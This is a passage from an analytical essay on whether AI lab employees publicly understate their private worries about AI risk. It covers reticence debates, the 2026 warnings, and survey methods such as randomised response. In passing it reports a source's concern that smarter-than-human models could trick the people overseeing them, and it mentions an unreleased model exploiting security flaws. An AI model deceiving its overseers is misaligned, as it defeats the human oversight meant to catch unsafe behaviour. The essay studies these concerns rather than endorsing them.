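The model also leaves out differences that matter at a lab. In its simplest form, everyone sees everyone else and each speaker has equal influence, but a chief scientist's warning probably reassures nervous colleagues more than an intern's does.

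### Why the open warnings of 2026 are hard to interpret

Many more lab employees warned openly about AI in 2026 than in earlier years. They may have become more worried, or they may have already held these views and found them easier to express.

| Evidence | If speaking became easier | If staff became more worried |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous estimates from the same people, before and after | Little change | A clear rise |
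| Private messages from earlier years | Already worried | Less worried than now |
| Timing of warnings | Soon after other people speak | Soon after new test results or incidents |
| Private estimates at labs where speaking is still costly | Little change | A rise there too |

Later recollections are weaker evidence. Kuran's article on revolutions, as summarised in *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, says that people who join a movement late often claim to have supported it for years. A lab employee who says in October 2026 "I've been worried since 2022" may be doing the same. Another may say "the new models changed my mind" because it is less embarrassing than admitting to four years of silence.

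In 2026 new evidence and new permission to speak arrived together, so the timing of public statements does little to separate their effects. Axios gives the sequence. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a pause mechanism. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and more than 1,200 lab employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

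Researchers had good reason to become more worried after the break-in. They could also see that founders and chief scientists were now voicing similar concerns, so a warning was much less likely to damage their careers. Altman said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". That sounds like a real change of mind, though a chief executive has other reasons to appear concerned in public.

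The public had changed too. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, which Lichtenberg compares with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. The warnings were similar, so their content is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Lichtenberg points to growing opposition to data centres, while *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) argues that people had become frightened enough to believe an old message. A larger and more sympathetic audience makes it easier for other employees to speak publicly, regardless of their private beliefs.

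The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Lichtenberg describes an information cascade, in which people reasonably stop relying on their own judgement because so many others have endorsed a belief. A researcher who privately put the risk at 5 percent might see a thousand colleagues sign a warning, assume they know something the researcher doesn't, and raise the estimate to 15 percent. The change would be sincere, and an anonymous survey would record it as such, even if most of those colleagues had signed only because others had.

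Separating these effects would require private estimates from before April 2026 and new ones from the same people after each major disclosure and each wave of public warnings.

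## Staff who stay quiet because they think it helps

Some lab staff practice strategic reticence. They could speak publicly about AI risk without breaking a contract or losing their job, but they choose to say less than they believe because they think silence will reduce risk more than speaking would. For example, a researcher might expect that staying out of the news will keep them in the meetings where managers decide how to test the next model.

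Outsiders can't easily tell whether an employee is staying quiet because they think it helps. The employee may instead be afraid, or may not care much about the subject. An employee who refuses to repeat a campaigner's message may disagree with it, in which case they aren't hiding anything. These people differ in what would get them to speak.

| Why the person is quiet | If speaking could no longer cost them money or their job | If they became convinced that speaking would lower the risk |
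|---|---|---|
| Fear | Speaks | May still stay quiet |
| Strategic reticence | Stays quiet if speaking would still cost them influence | Speaks |
| Indifference | Stays quiet | Stays quiet |
| Disagreement with campaigners | Gives their own view, not the campaigners' | Gives their own view, not the campaigners' |

Motives are often mixed, and an employee who is afraid to speak out may prefer to think of their silence as a strategy. Staff who think the risk is low may also have strategic reasons to keep quiet. Someone on a safety team who puts it at 2 percent, for example, might not say so because they don't want to weaken support for safety rules they still consider worthwhile. The published arguments are almost all about worried staff, so there is little evidence of how often this happens.

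In *Career update*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher leaving Google DeepMind, said publicly that getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He shared the details only with Google colleagues because he saw no "compelling public interest" in publishing them. This is a mild case of reticence, and it concerned research approval rather than extinction.

### The argument for silence

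The case for strategic reticence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Influence inside a lab depends on the trust of colleagues and managers.
2. Public criticism uses up some of that trust.
3. Inside influence lowers the risk of catastrophe more than publicity does.
4. A worried employee should therefore speak up internally and stay quiet in public.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because speaking publicly rarely destroys all of a person's influence. Suppose an employee's inside work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 in a million, and a public statement would lower it by 3 in a million. They should stay quiet if speaking would end their influence, or even halve it, because they would lose 10 or 5 to gain 3. But if it would reduce their influence by only a fifth, they would lose 2 and gain 3, so they should speak. Nobody has numbers this precise, but the choice depends heavily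 on how much influence a person would lose by making one public statement.

### What campaigners asked for

Several lab employees tested this argument in an online debate in 2025. The campaigners who started it addressed people who had joined a lab to make AI safer, but who thought the race between labs was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment and would prefer a ban. The campaigners asked them to say so publicly, even if they kept their jobs. An employee could say that the best plan was an international agreement not to build dangerous superintelligence, and that their own work was a fallback in case that failed.

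The campaigners also wanted influential staff to press their lab to let employees say such things without retaliation. If the lab refused, they wanted those staff to tell the public. They asked everyone else in the AI safety community to praise employees who spoke out and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined a lab and kept quiet.

That last request could lead some employees to endorse a ban they have doubts about, adding to the safety community's existing pressure to overstate. One participant predicted that pressure to make extreme statements would become common if the norm took hold. The campaigners replied that they didn't want anyone to say something they didn't believe. Even so, an answer is weaker evidence of what people think when they are rewarded for giving it.

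### How much influence does speaking cost?

Neel Nanda gave the fullest defence of staying quiet. According to 80,000 Hours, he runs a team at Google DeepMind that tries to work out why AI models do what they do. He worried that if safety researchers' statements caused bad publicity, senior managers would come to see them as troublemakers and be harder to persuade on important decisions, so one researcher's outburst could reduce the whole safety team's influence. He wasn't worried that a lab would fire someone for one candid remark, since that would create a martyr.

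Nanda also said that companies let staff speak to journalists and podcasters partly because they trust them to avoid damaging headlines, and that press offices often demand the right to edit a podcast. Someone who causes trouble may not get permission again. Nanda said he tries to say only true things and avoids topics where he can't say anything worthwhile. He accepted that a listener who thought he was speaking his mind fully might draw wrong conclusions, but he considered that risk acceptable. He did not give a private probability, so his remarks don't show how large any gap is.

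Other employees' experience suggests that the consequences of speaking up vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in the debate that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it from killing everyone seemed really bad, and had said so repeatedly before. Axios reported that in July 2026 Gao was still at OpenAI and calling for a coordinated slowdown "to survive". Outsiders can't tell whether managers now listen to Gao less. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable said they regularly expressed alarm inside the company with little social penalty, but didn't expect the same to be true at other labs.

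The risk of speaking publicly also changes over time. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that the idea of racing forward "at all costs" seemed absurd, Axios reported. A junior colleague who said something similar then was taking a smaller risk than one who said it in 2025.

Some staff may overestimate what they would lose by speaking publicly because they are afraid. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a vague fear of speaking out, often with no specific consequence that seemed worth fearing in hindsight. At one point they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, but were still scared of angering people enough to be fired. If this is common, some staff who say they stay quiet to preserve their influence are actually doing so out of anxiety.

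### Does inside influence achieve more than publicity?

Nanda doubted that a few more public warnings would change anything when Geoffrey Hinton was already giving them. He would have been shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, had publicly asked every company, including their own, to stop. He argued that even if half of all lab safety staff did so, the other half would disagree and politicians would still see a divided field. *Pacing the Frontier* had 867 named signatories by 28 July 2026, but they made a much weaker request, so the number doesn't prove him wrong.

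Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to superintelligence development, replied that politicians notice what lab staff don't say. He argued that a company would stand out by saying "please stop everyone, including us", but not by saying "there are risks", as any company might. He said several elected officials had remarked on the absence of such calls to stop. He thought a dozen respected people at one lab could make the position easier for colleagues to express by stating it publicly, which is the threshold model applied to a small group.

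Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation posts by promising a bill, Fortune (2026) reported, which shows how much attention one employee can get. But Sanders already wanted to regulate AI, and promising a bill does not in itself lower the risk of extinction. Most warnings also get far less attention, so an employee deciding whether to speak has to weigh a small chance of reaching a very large audience. Coxon was leaving anyway and had no inside influence left to protect.

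The benefits of inside influence are harder to see. A researcher who persuades managers to delay a dangerous model may never be able to talk about it. It is also unclear whether quiet persuasion contributed to Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that Jack Clark was one of the two people who presented the call. Eight months earlier, Clark had said publicly that he was afraid of AI. The company's leaders may have needed no persuading, or may have been responding to outside pressure.

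Failed attempts to influence a lab from inside become public more often than successful ones, because people who fail may resign and explain why. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's main safety team, had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time" before reaching a breaking point, according to Fortune (2025). His seniority makes his case stronger evidence that inside influence can fail. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reports that Richard Ngo, who had worked there since 2021, told colleagues on leaving that he had gradually realised how much harder it was to help make advanced AI "go well". But people who feel they are making progress usually stay, so judging by resignations overstates how often inside influence fails.

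Participants also disagreed about an example from Washington. The former OpenAI and DeepMind employee argued that years of discreet lobbying there had mattered little once ChatGPT made AI risk an acceptable subject. Another participant pointed out that the change came from a product rather than from people saying what they believed. If so, the example shows that discreet lobbying achieved little, but it doesn't show that speaking openly would have achieved more.

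Nanda proposed internal memos as a compromise. An employee could write a frank case for concern, circulate it widely at work and show colleagues the most convincing examples of alarming behaviour in current models. Soares agreed that this was probably better than speaking publicly for a little-known researcher, though he still wanted people to mention their alarm whenever they gave interviews. A memo may change what managers believe, but it does not inform the public, and company lawyers have reason to discourage such written records.

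### Staff who disagree with the campaigners

Several people in the debate declined to call for a ban because they didn't want one. One OpenAI employee thought dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but called the odds of it killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades "tiny". They opposed a general pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power build up for a sudden jump when the pause ended. They would happily have supported a ban limited to dangerous superintelligence.

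Others objected to the timing. A participant who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause now thought the call had been premature. They argued that any pause would probably be short, and that a later one could use better evidence and AI systems that do safety research. They also thought that calling for a pause too early might use up political support. Nanda thought governments were unlikely to agree to a ban or to carry it out well, and that he could do more good by supporting policies that were more likely to succeed.

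Some researchers object only to the wording of public statements. A commenter on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* criticised campaigners for writing a statement first and then asking researchers to sign it. Researchers who want to say exactly what they believe will often refuse to sign a text designed to persuade the public. Vague wording, on the other hand, can win agreement from people who are less worried. Nanda noted that even people who expect researchers to solve the safety problem in time could agree with Gao's remark about racing. So someone who refuses to sign may still be worried, and it may be hard to tell how worried the signers are.

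### Is it lying?

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe attacked the practice of hiding one's beliefs for strategic reasons. They consider it lying when this predictably misleads others, even if every sentence is true. They claim that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress toward human-level AI should stop, but publicly promoted "responsible scaling policies", under which a company keeps building more capable models as long as it meets certain safety conditions.

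Leahy and Gabe's best point is that one person's silence makes it harder for others to speak. They say that people repeatedly told them they were a minority voice, because others who agreed in private wouldn't say so publicly. An employee who considers only the trust they would lose by speaking overlooks the harm their silence does to their allies.

Readers raised two good objections. One reader compared the scaling policies to a minimum wage, where someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide that they prefer $20. The same reader thought "misleading" was a fairer word than "lying" for most of what the essay describes. Another asked whether most people at the labs believed that progress should stop, and worried that campaigners would treat real disagreement as dishonesty. Leahy and Gabe base their claim on private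 conversations, but they don't say how many people told them this or how many disagreed.

### Does blunt speech work?

Soares makes a more practical case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He describes a dinner at which he urged the guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The guests softened their views, and even the boldest suggested only that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

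Soares's main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a striking result for such a blunt book, but the sample is tiny, and Soares acknowledges that most people who work in AI declined to comment. Most elected officials also declined, though some praised the book privately. Soares also leads an organisation known for this view, so publishing the book was much less risky for him than it would be for a lab employee.

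Soares and a friend who helped write California's SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, disagreed about why it failed. The friend thought it was slightly too controversial. Soares, who had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, thought that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry, and that modest reporting requirements looked suspicious coming from people who feared everyone would die. He admits that the bill's failure fits both explanations. The friend was later surprised by the book's endorsements but still wasn't sure that a blunter bill would have done better, since a message that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

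### An employee who published a full position

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spoke openly about AI risk when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to work on the character of its AI model Claude. He wrote that the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of "destroying the entire future of the human species" and that Anthropic might play an important part in causing this. He added that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

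Carlsmith had agreed with Anthropic in advance that he would need its approval to publish about his own work there, but could write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He would keep the press office informally updated. He still expected social pressure, and worried that colleagues or company shares might change what he believed as well as what he said. He said that if the job kept him from writing what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave, but he did not promise to object publicly every time he disagreed with Anthropic.

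In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), which covers the case for and against slowing down, Carlsmith asks readers to suppose that the chance of extinction is 50 percent if their country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if a rival does, and 10 percent if both hold back. Racing then lowers the risk from 60 to 50 percent if the rival is also racing, but raises it from 10 to 50 percent if the rival is holding back. Each country may therefore want to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Carlsmith concludes that assuming the other side will race can be self-fulfilling. The same reasoning counts against staying quiet for strategic reasons, because lab staff who want restraint but never say so make it look less likely than it is.

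He also takes the harm from delay seriously. He assumes that 0.75 percent of people die each year and that threats other than AI carry a 0.1 percent annual chance of existential catastrophe. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for at least the first few years.

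Carlsmith worries more about enforcement. If researchers keep halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He also fears that international controls would concentrate power dangerously or help authoritarian countries catch up. He supports serious efforts to slow AI down when safety requires it, but rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban.

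A headline such as "Anthropic employee backs AI slowdown" would be accurate but leave out most of this. Carlsmith's example doesn't show that a typical employee could be this frank, since he was an established writer who negotiated his terms before he started.

### "The risks are serious"

Suppose a researcher privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent and tells a legislative committee that "the risks are serious". The statement is true, but whether it understates or overstates the researcher's belief, and by how much, depends on how the researcher expects the committee to interpret it.

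| What the researcher expects listeners to hear | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | −25 points | Understatement |
| 30 percent | 0 | No gap |
| 60 percent | +30 points | Overstatement |

A researcher who chose the phrase because it would sound like 5 percent has misled the committee, even if they did it to protect their influence and prevent a disaster. The committee is left with an estimate 25 points below the researcher's own, whether this is called lying, as Leahy and Gabe would call it, or misleading, as their critics would.

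A committee member might then ask, "How likely is it?" The researcher could answer "I'd rather not give a number", which reveals that they are holding something back. Saying "Nobody can put a number on it" would be misleading if they privately have one, and saying "very unlikely" would be a lie.

A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay describes a similar case at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then turned to jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a fellow witness, objected that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission, which seems too strong, because Blumenthal had just read Altman's view on extinction aloud. But Altman's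 answer was much vaguer than his earlier statement, and he didn't tell the senators how likely he thought extinction was.

Nanda says audiences should deal with this problem by assuming that company employees aren't speaking their minds fully. That would close the gap only if listeners knew how much each speaker was holding back and in which direction. A listener who doubles the risk implied by every calm statement will come closer to the view of the researcher who thinks the risk is 30 percent, but will exaggerate the views of a colleague who really thinks it is 5 percent.

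### Can outsiders check?

An employee whose quiet influence is working and one who is fooling themselves may both say that they are having an effect, that they can't reveal the details and that someone less careful would otherwise have their job. Both also keep a large salary. Sincerity doesn't settle which of the two an employee is, since people can come to believe whatever makes their job easier to defend. The campaigners in the 2025 debate suggested that staff ask themselves how surprised they would be to end up regretting that they had joined or going along with the company.

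An employee who stays quiet in public to protect their influence inside the lab should be using that influence, so their colleagues should know how worried they are. If their colleagues don't know either, the employee is more likely to be afraid to speak, indifferent, or less worried than campaigners assume. Internal messages could sometimes show which explanation is right, but outsiders rarely see them.

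An employee who says their silence helps could also make that claim testable by writing down what they expect to achieve by a certain date and what would make them speak out or leave, then giving the note to someone they trust outside the company. If the date passed with nothing achieved and the employee still gave the same argument for silence, that person would have good reason to doubt it.

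## What anonymous surveys show and what they miss

The most direct way to measure the gap would be to ask lab staff the same question twice, once anonymously and once on the record. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

Asking the same employees twice, once anonymously and once by name, would be hard. Researchers would have to match each person's two answers to measure the gap, which would reveal who gave the anonymous one. People might also repeat their first answer to seem consistent. A better design would split, say, 400 employees at random and ask half of them anonymously and half by name. The two halves should hold similar private views, so the difference between their average answers would estimate the average gap. If answers varied as much as they did in a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, described below, that difference would have a standard error (the typical size of an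 error due to chance) of about 2.4 points, and researchers could detect a gap of 5 points or so.

An average can hide gaps that cancel out, for instance if a fifth of the staff understate the risk by 20 points and another fifth overstate it by 20. More people would also refuse to answer by name than anonymously. If 180 of the 200 people in the anonymous half replied but only 90 in the named half did, the researchers could no longer assume that the two sets of answers came from similar people. They would still learn that about half of those willing to answer anonymously won't answer by name.

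### A survey from 2021

The existing surveys of staff were all anonymous. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the nonprofit MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They included staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers at MIRI and three other organisations that don't build frontier models. Forty-four people (about 38 percent) replied.

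Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research, and then because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20 percent for the first question and 30 percent for the second, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. Individual answers ranged from about 2 percent to 98 percent.

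These numbers are weak evidence of what lab staff believe. No respondent marked DeepMind as their employer. Among those who marked OpenAI, the median answer to the second question was 26 percent and the mean was about 21 percent, while the mean among the five from MIRI was 80 percent. Seventeen people didn't give an affiliation.

The questions also confused some respondents. One who answered 50 percent to the second question added that the answer would be more like 15 percent on the most plausible narrow reading. A future "drastically" worse than it could have been might still be better than the present, so these figures aren't estimates of the chance of extinction.

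The survey tested one belief about what researchers privately think. In 2017, after talking to a researcher elsewhere, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would put a similar risk above 10 percent. In 2021, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58 percent) did. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that the result cast some doubt on the prediction.

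### Were the anonymous answers higher than the public ones?

One reader of Bensinger's results made a rough version of the ideal comparison, using a database they kept of about 15 earlier estimates of AI risk, many of them given publicly by researchers at the same organisations. The anonymous results were about the fourth highest. The reader had expected them to fall near the middle because they came from 44 people rather than one.

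Reluctance to sound alarming could explain this. Bensinger argued that someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. Another participant recalled two conversations with people who might have been put off by high probabilities of powerful AI arriving soon. The participant gave unusually low numbers both times and only noticed afterwards. If that is common, some staff may understate their views without meaning to.

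But three other anonymous surveys produced lower estimates than Bensinger's, so anonymity alone can't explain the difference. One of them, from around the same time, had 75 respondents and did not include OpenAI or DeepMind. Its organisers asked about an existential catastrophe due to AI from any cause, including deliberate misuse. That covers more possibilities than Bensinger's second question, so the answers should have been higher, but the median was only 10 percent.

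That survey used a multiple-choice list with 14 options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal, whereas Bensinger's had a blank for people to fill in. MIRI staff also made up 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey, compared with 1 of 43 in the other. Differences in format and recruitment can therefore change the results by as much as the gap a researcher hopes to find.

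### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees in a survey, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Half of the answers fell between 14 and 50 percent. One respondent put extinction alone below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

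The organisers did not report the response rate or how many respondents worked at labs. They warned that people who work on existential risk have usually already decided that it deserves attention. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the median among AI researchers in the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Critics complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views. One critic listed Anthropic's staff and allies among five groups that a representative meeting would include, and an attendee replied that about half of those groups had been decently represented.

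*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) uses a sample with a known share of lab staff. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier labs and four used to. About 14 percent of the 182 people invited took part. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

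Interviews like these are confidential but not fully anonymous, because the interviewer knows who is speaking. Field and colleagues found participants through published papers, conference workshops and recommendations from other participants, and the subject probably attracted people who already took it seriously. The interviewers asked how much the subject worried participants compared with other AI risks, but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

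The interviews are more useful for learning how freely staff talk. All the participants at frontier companies reported regular internal discussions of AI systems that improve themselves. One was impressed that the company's leaders "talk openly" about the worries and encourage staff to think about them. Another contrasted this with universities, where researchers feared losing funding if they raised the subject. So at least some lab staff found this risk easier to discuss at work than they would have in academia, but we can't infer from this how freely they could discuss it with a journalist. Staff who felt unable to raise it at work may also have been less likely to agree to be interviewed.

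The only recent survey designed for frontier lab staff is from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). In 2026 it invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to complete a five-minute questionnaire and an optional ten-minute extension. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and its ethics board approved the questions. They cover which concerns staff know about, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and where staff can take them. AIWI has promised a report but had apparently not published one by early December 2026.

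Even a survey with many responses would measure only part of the gap. An employee who ticks "fear of losing my job" as a barrier to speaking has not revealed whether they think the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. Still, if many staff reported keeping a specific safety concern from the public, that would be much better evidence of withheld concern than silence alone.

In an earlier AIWI survey of lab insiders, most respondents didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with AIWI's founder. Roughly half weren't confident they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. These results are weaker evidence if only a few people answered, but they suggest that some employees may also stay silent because they don't know whether what they saw is alarming.

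| Survey or interviews | Who took part | Response rate | Known lab staff | Main result on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | About 38% | Some from OpenAI, none marked DeepMind | Medians of 20% and 30% |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 leaders in the field | Not reported | Not reported | Median of 25% |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 interviews | 25 AI researchers | About 14% | 7 current, 4 former | 20 of 25 put automated AI research among the gravest risks |
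| AIWI, 2026 | Staff of six companies | Not yet published | Open only to lab staff | Not yet published |

Larger surveys of AI researchers, such as the University College London one that Karanam describes, reached mostly people outside the frontier labs. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a November 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but lab staff may not share that view. Anonymous answers can also be sincere but poorly informed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

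### Anonymous sources and loosely worded polls

Journalists also collect anonymous views from lab staff, but their reporting can't show what percentage of staff hold a given view. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

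Reporters look for people with something to say, and staff who think everything is going well have little reason to contact a reporter. If the two companies had 5,000 employees between them, 25 sources would be half of one percent of the staff. The rest might agree with those sources or think they were exaggerating. Testimony like this is good evidence that a view exists inside a lab, but it can't show how common the view is. It can also include details that no questionnaire would elicit. One researcher, for example, told Mills that models smarter than people could trick the people overseeing them, which would defeat many current safety methods.

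The same applies to an earlier report that the US government commissioned. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, wrote that workers at some leading AI companies had significant concerns about the safety of their work. One of the report's co-authors called the level of concern "difficult to overstate", but this was an impression of the people they had met, not an estimate for the whole workforce.

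Poll percentages can be misleading too. An October 2026 poll by Movchan Agency led to the headline "82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety". *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that those respondents had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. That would include someone who once chose not to mention that a chatbot gets dates wrong. "AI workers" also covers far more people than the staff of frontier labs. In the same poll, nearly a quarter said their company overstated what its AI could do, so some of the concerns people kept to themselves may have been that the technology was weaker than advertised.

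### Why anonymity is not enough

The results of even a perfectly anonymous survey depend on who replies. Bensinger's 44 respondents gave a mean of about 30 percent on the first question, but 73 people didn't answer. Depending on what those 73 believed, the mean for everyone asked could have been from about 11 to 74 percent.

A low response rate could bias the result in either direction. Worried staff may be more willing to answer a survey about AI risk, and staff who find the subject silly may ignore it, both of which would raise the average level of concern. But the most worried staff may also be the most afraid that their employer will find out, and their absence would lower the average. Researchers can look for this bias by choosing 50 non-respondents at random and trying much harder to reach them, perhaps by paying them. If those 50 give similar answers to the original respondents, the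 original result becomes more credible.

Removing names doesn't always prevent identification. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, and a survey asks for team, seniority and year of joining. There might be 150 people on safety teams, 30 of them senior, and only three of those who joined before 2022. A manager who saw the answers of one of those three would have a one in three chance of guessing who it was, and perhaps a better chance if the person had written a comment in a recognisable style. Details published with the results can also help identify someone. Field and colleagues list one participant only as a PhD student in academia, but an appendix names the student's university.

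Researchers can protect anonymity by dropping identifying questions or combining small groups, but they then learn less. In Bensinger's survey, the 17 people who gave no affiliation had a mean of about 45 percent on the second question, compared with 28 percent for those who named an employer other than MIRI. Lab staff with high estimates may have preferred to hide where they worked, or several of the 17 may have been from MIRI. Without their affiliations, it is impossible to tell.

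A survey of lab staff also has to keep out people who don't work at labs. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a survey and a coordinated work stoppage, raises the problem of confirming employment without alerting employers or linking answers to individuals. Its author doubted there was any "zero-risk way to authenticate a work email address". A company may be able to see the confirmation message, and the pollster would hold a list of participants that hackers could steal or a court might demand.

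AIWI avoids work email and plans to judge whether respondents are genuine partly by how it recruited them. The questionnaire also includes trivia questions that only insiders at these companies should be able to answer, and AIWI looks for contradictory answers and odd patterns in how people move through the pages. These checks should catch most pranksters, but they would work less well against a former employee who remembers the trivia or a real employee who fills in the form several times.

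AIWI promises "no metadata collection" in its publicity, but says in its explanation of these checks that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements are compatible if AIWI records only things like completion times, which don't identify anyone. But a nervous employee who notices both may decide not to complete the survey.

Splitting the work between two organisations would help protect anonymity. One could check that a person works at a lab and give them a random code without recording who received it. The other could collect the answers and accept each code only once. Neither could link a person to their answers unless the two secretly cooperated.

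Some staff won't trust the pollster's motives. Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of campaigns about existential risk have given money to AI Impacts, the group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suspect that the funding influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions about existential risk. Bensinger acknowledged that his respondents knew he put a high probability on AI risk, and that some may have raised their answers to fit in. A survey run by a lab's own management might push answers lower.

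Anonymity also makes it safe to exaggerate. Staff know that journalists and legislators will read the results, and nobody can hold them to an extreme answer later. Suppose 180 of 200 respondents honestly give an average of 8 percent and the other 20 say 90 percent because they want stricter laws. The mean would double to about 16 percent. Employees who own shares could also enter zeros to calm investors, but this would change the mean much less because the honest average is only 8 percent. The median would barely move either way, so surveys should report it along with the full spread of answers. AIWI tries to reduce the temptation by promising not to rank the companies, so respondents can't use their answers to make their employer look better or worse than a rival.

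### Randomised response

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask a sensitive question so that even the pollster can't tell what any one person believes. It is called randomised response. A lab employee might receive these two opposite statements:

- A: "I think there is at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction."
- B: "I think the chance is below 10 percent."

The employee tosses two coins in private. If both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, they say whether statement B is true. Otherwise they say whether statement A is true. The pollster hears only "yes" or "no" and doesn't know which statement the answer refers to.

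The pollster can still estimate how many people believe A. Let *p* be the probability that a person responds to A, and let *π* be the share of people who believe it. Those people say yes when they respond to A, and everyone else says yes when they respond to B. So the expected share of yes answers is

*share of yes* = *pπ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*)

Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*share of yes* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

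With the two coins, *p* is 0.75. If 400 people take part and 45 percent say yes, the estimate is (0.45 + 0.75 − 1) / (1.5 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 percent.

The coin flips add noise, so the standard error of this estimate is about 5 points, compared with about 2.4 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. To match that precision, the pollster would need roughly four times as many people, or about 1,650.

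The coins also only partly protect respondents. If 40 percent of staff believe A, a manager who learned that someone had said yes could calculate a 67 percent chance that this person believed it. A value of *p* closer to one half would hide each person's belief better but make the estimate less precise.

| Chance of responding to statement A (*p*) | Standard error with 400 people | Chance that someone who says yes believes A |
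|---|---|---|
| 1 (a direct question) | 2.4 points | 100% |
| 0.9 | 3.1 points | 86% |
| 0.75 | 5.0 points | 67% |
| 0.6 | 12.5 points | 50% |

The table assumes that 40 percent of staff really believe A and that everyone follows the instructions. Some people won't, because saying yes feels dangerous even when the coin toss requires it. If one in ten said no regardless, the share of yes answers would fall from 45 to 40.5 percent, and the estimate would drop from 40 to 31 percent. The method also doesn't correct for people who don't respond to the survey, and someone who wants to exaggerate can ignore the coins and say yes.

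### How much do people usually conceal?

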